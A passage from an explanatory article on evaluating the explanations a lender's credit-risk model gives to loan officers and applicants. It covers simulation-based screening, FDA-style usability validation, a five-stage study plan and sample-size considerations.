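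One of their tools trains a model on exactly what a user would see. For the lender, this would be the application, the estimated risk and the explanation, and the model would learn to predict whether the borrower repaid. It should predict this better than a model trained without the explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that people did significantly better with the explanations this method selected than with others. The method's results also matched the disappointing outcome of the study with fraud analysts.

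A good result in this screening shows only that the information is present, since the trained model doesn't reproduce how people read, hurry or lose interest. The lender should use screening to discard clear failures, not to settle the final ranking. If screening scores had no connection with usefulness, keeping the top three of ten formats would discard the best one 70% of the time. The lender can reduce this risk by including one or two rejected formats in a small study with volunteers. If the rejected formats do as well as those kept, the screening score is not identifying the more useful formats. Such a study can be inexpensive, as Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario with online participants at about 50 dollars.

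Medical device makers separate testing during development from the final evaluation more strictly. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance encourages them to run formative tests on early designs and prototypes, find the mistakes that users make, and change the design. The validation test must use the final design, with participants who represent the intended users and receive only the training that real users would get. Under realistic conditions, participants carry out every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users.

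This kind of validation has no overall pass mark. The maker investigates each mistake, asks participants why it happened, and considers whether a better design could reduce the danger. If the maker changes the design, it tests the new version. A test with fifteen people has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, but is too small to show a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 80%. It can therefore check whether people can use an explanation without serious mistakes, but does not replace an experiment on whether the explanation improves their decisions. The lender's critical tasks might include an applicant finding an error in the file and an officer noticing that the model has misjudged a self-employed borrower.

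### A staged plan for the lender

Suppose the lender has 60 officers. It could combine these approaches as follows.

1. **Check the computation.** The developers test four attribution methods on past refusals and drop any method that fails. They also confirm that the template turns the main factors into the right words. No users take part.
2. **Find misunderstandings.** Fifteen officers read drafts in three rounds of five, and five paid readers with experience of being refused credit join each round. The developers revise the drafts between rounds and keep no score.
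3. **Narrow the choice.** Online volunteers see invented applications in several formats, with one group seeing no explanation, and say when the model is probably wrong. Language models can help to choose which wordings to try, but they don't decide which format wins.
4. **Rehearse the final study.** The 15 officers from the drafting rounds go through the whole procedure on their usual screens, using spare files. The lender fixes faults in the procedure and measures how much individual scores vary.
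5. **Freeze the version and judge it.** An assessor from outside the project opens the sealed files and randomly gives half of the remaining 45 officers the explanations. The lender has already written down the pass mark. A separate group of 100 new readers tests the letter.

Officers who helped with the drafts cannot take part in the final study, so formative work leaves fewer participants for it. If each officer decides 20 files and scores vary as Baer and colleagues assumed, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be 12.5 points with all 60 officers and about 14.5 points with the remaining 45. The study could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. The lender could have each officer decide some files with explanations and others without, or recruit officers from a partner bank, but it should not lower its standard of proof because it has too few officers.

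The final evaluation of the letter needs more readers than the tests of its drafts. If seven of eight readers find the planted error, the true rate could be anywhere from 53% to 98%. If 88 of 100 find it, the range is 80% to 93%.

Before launch, the lender should also decide which later changes will require which tests. If a word in the letter is replaced with a clearer one, checking the template and trying the letter on five new readers may be enough. If the model is retrained, the lender should repeat the computed tests and check how many letters now give different reasons. A new format, a new group of applicants or a new task for the officers calls for another frozen version and another set of sealed files. Monitoring can reveal unplanned changes of this kind, as when freelancers began to apply through the new website.
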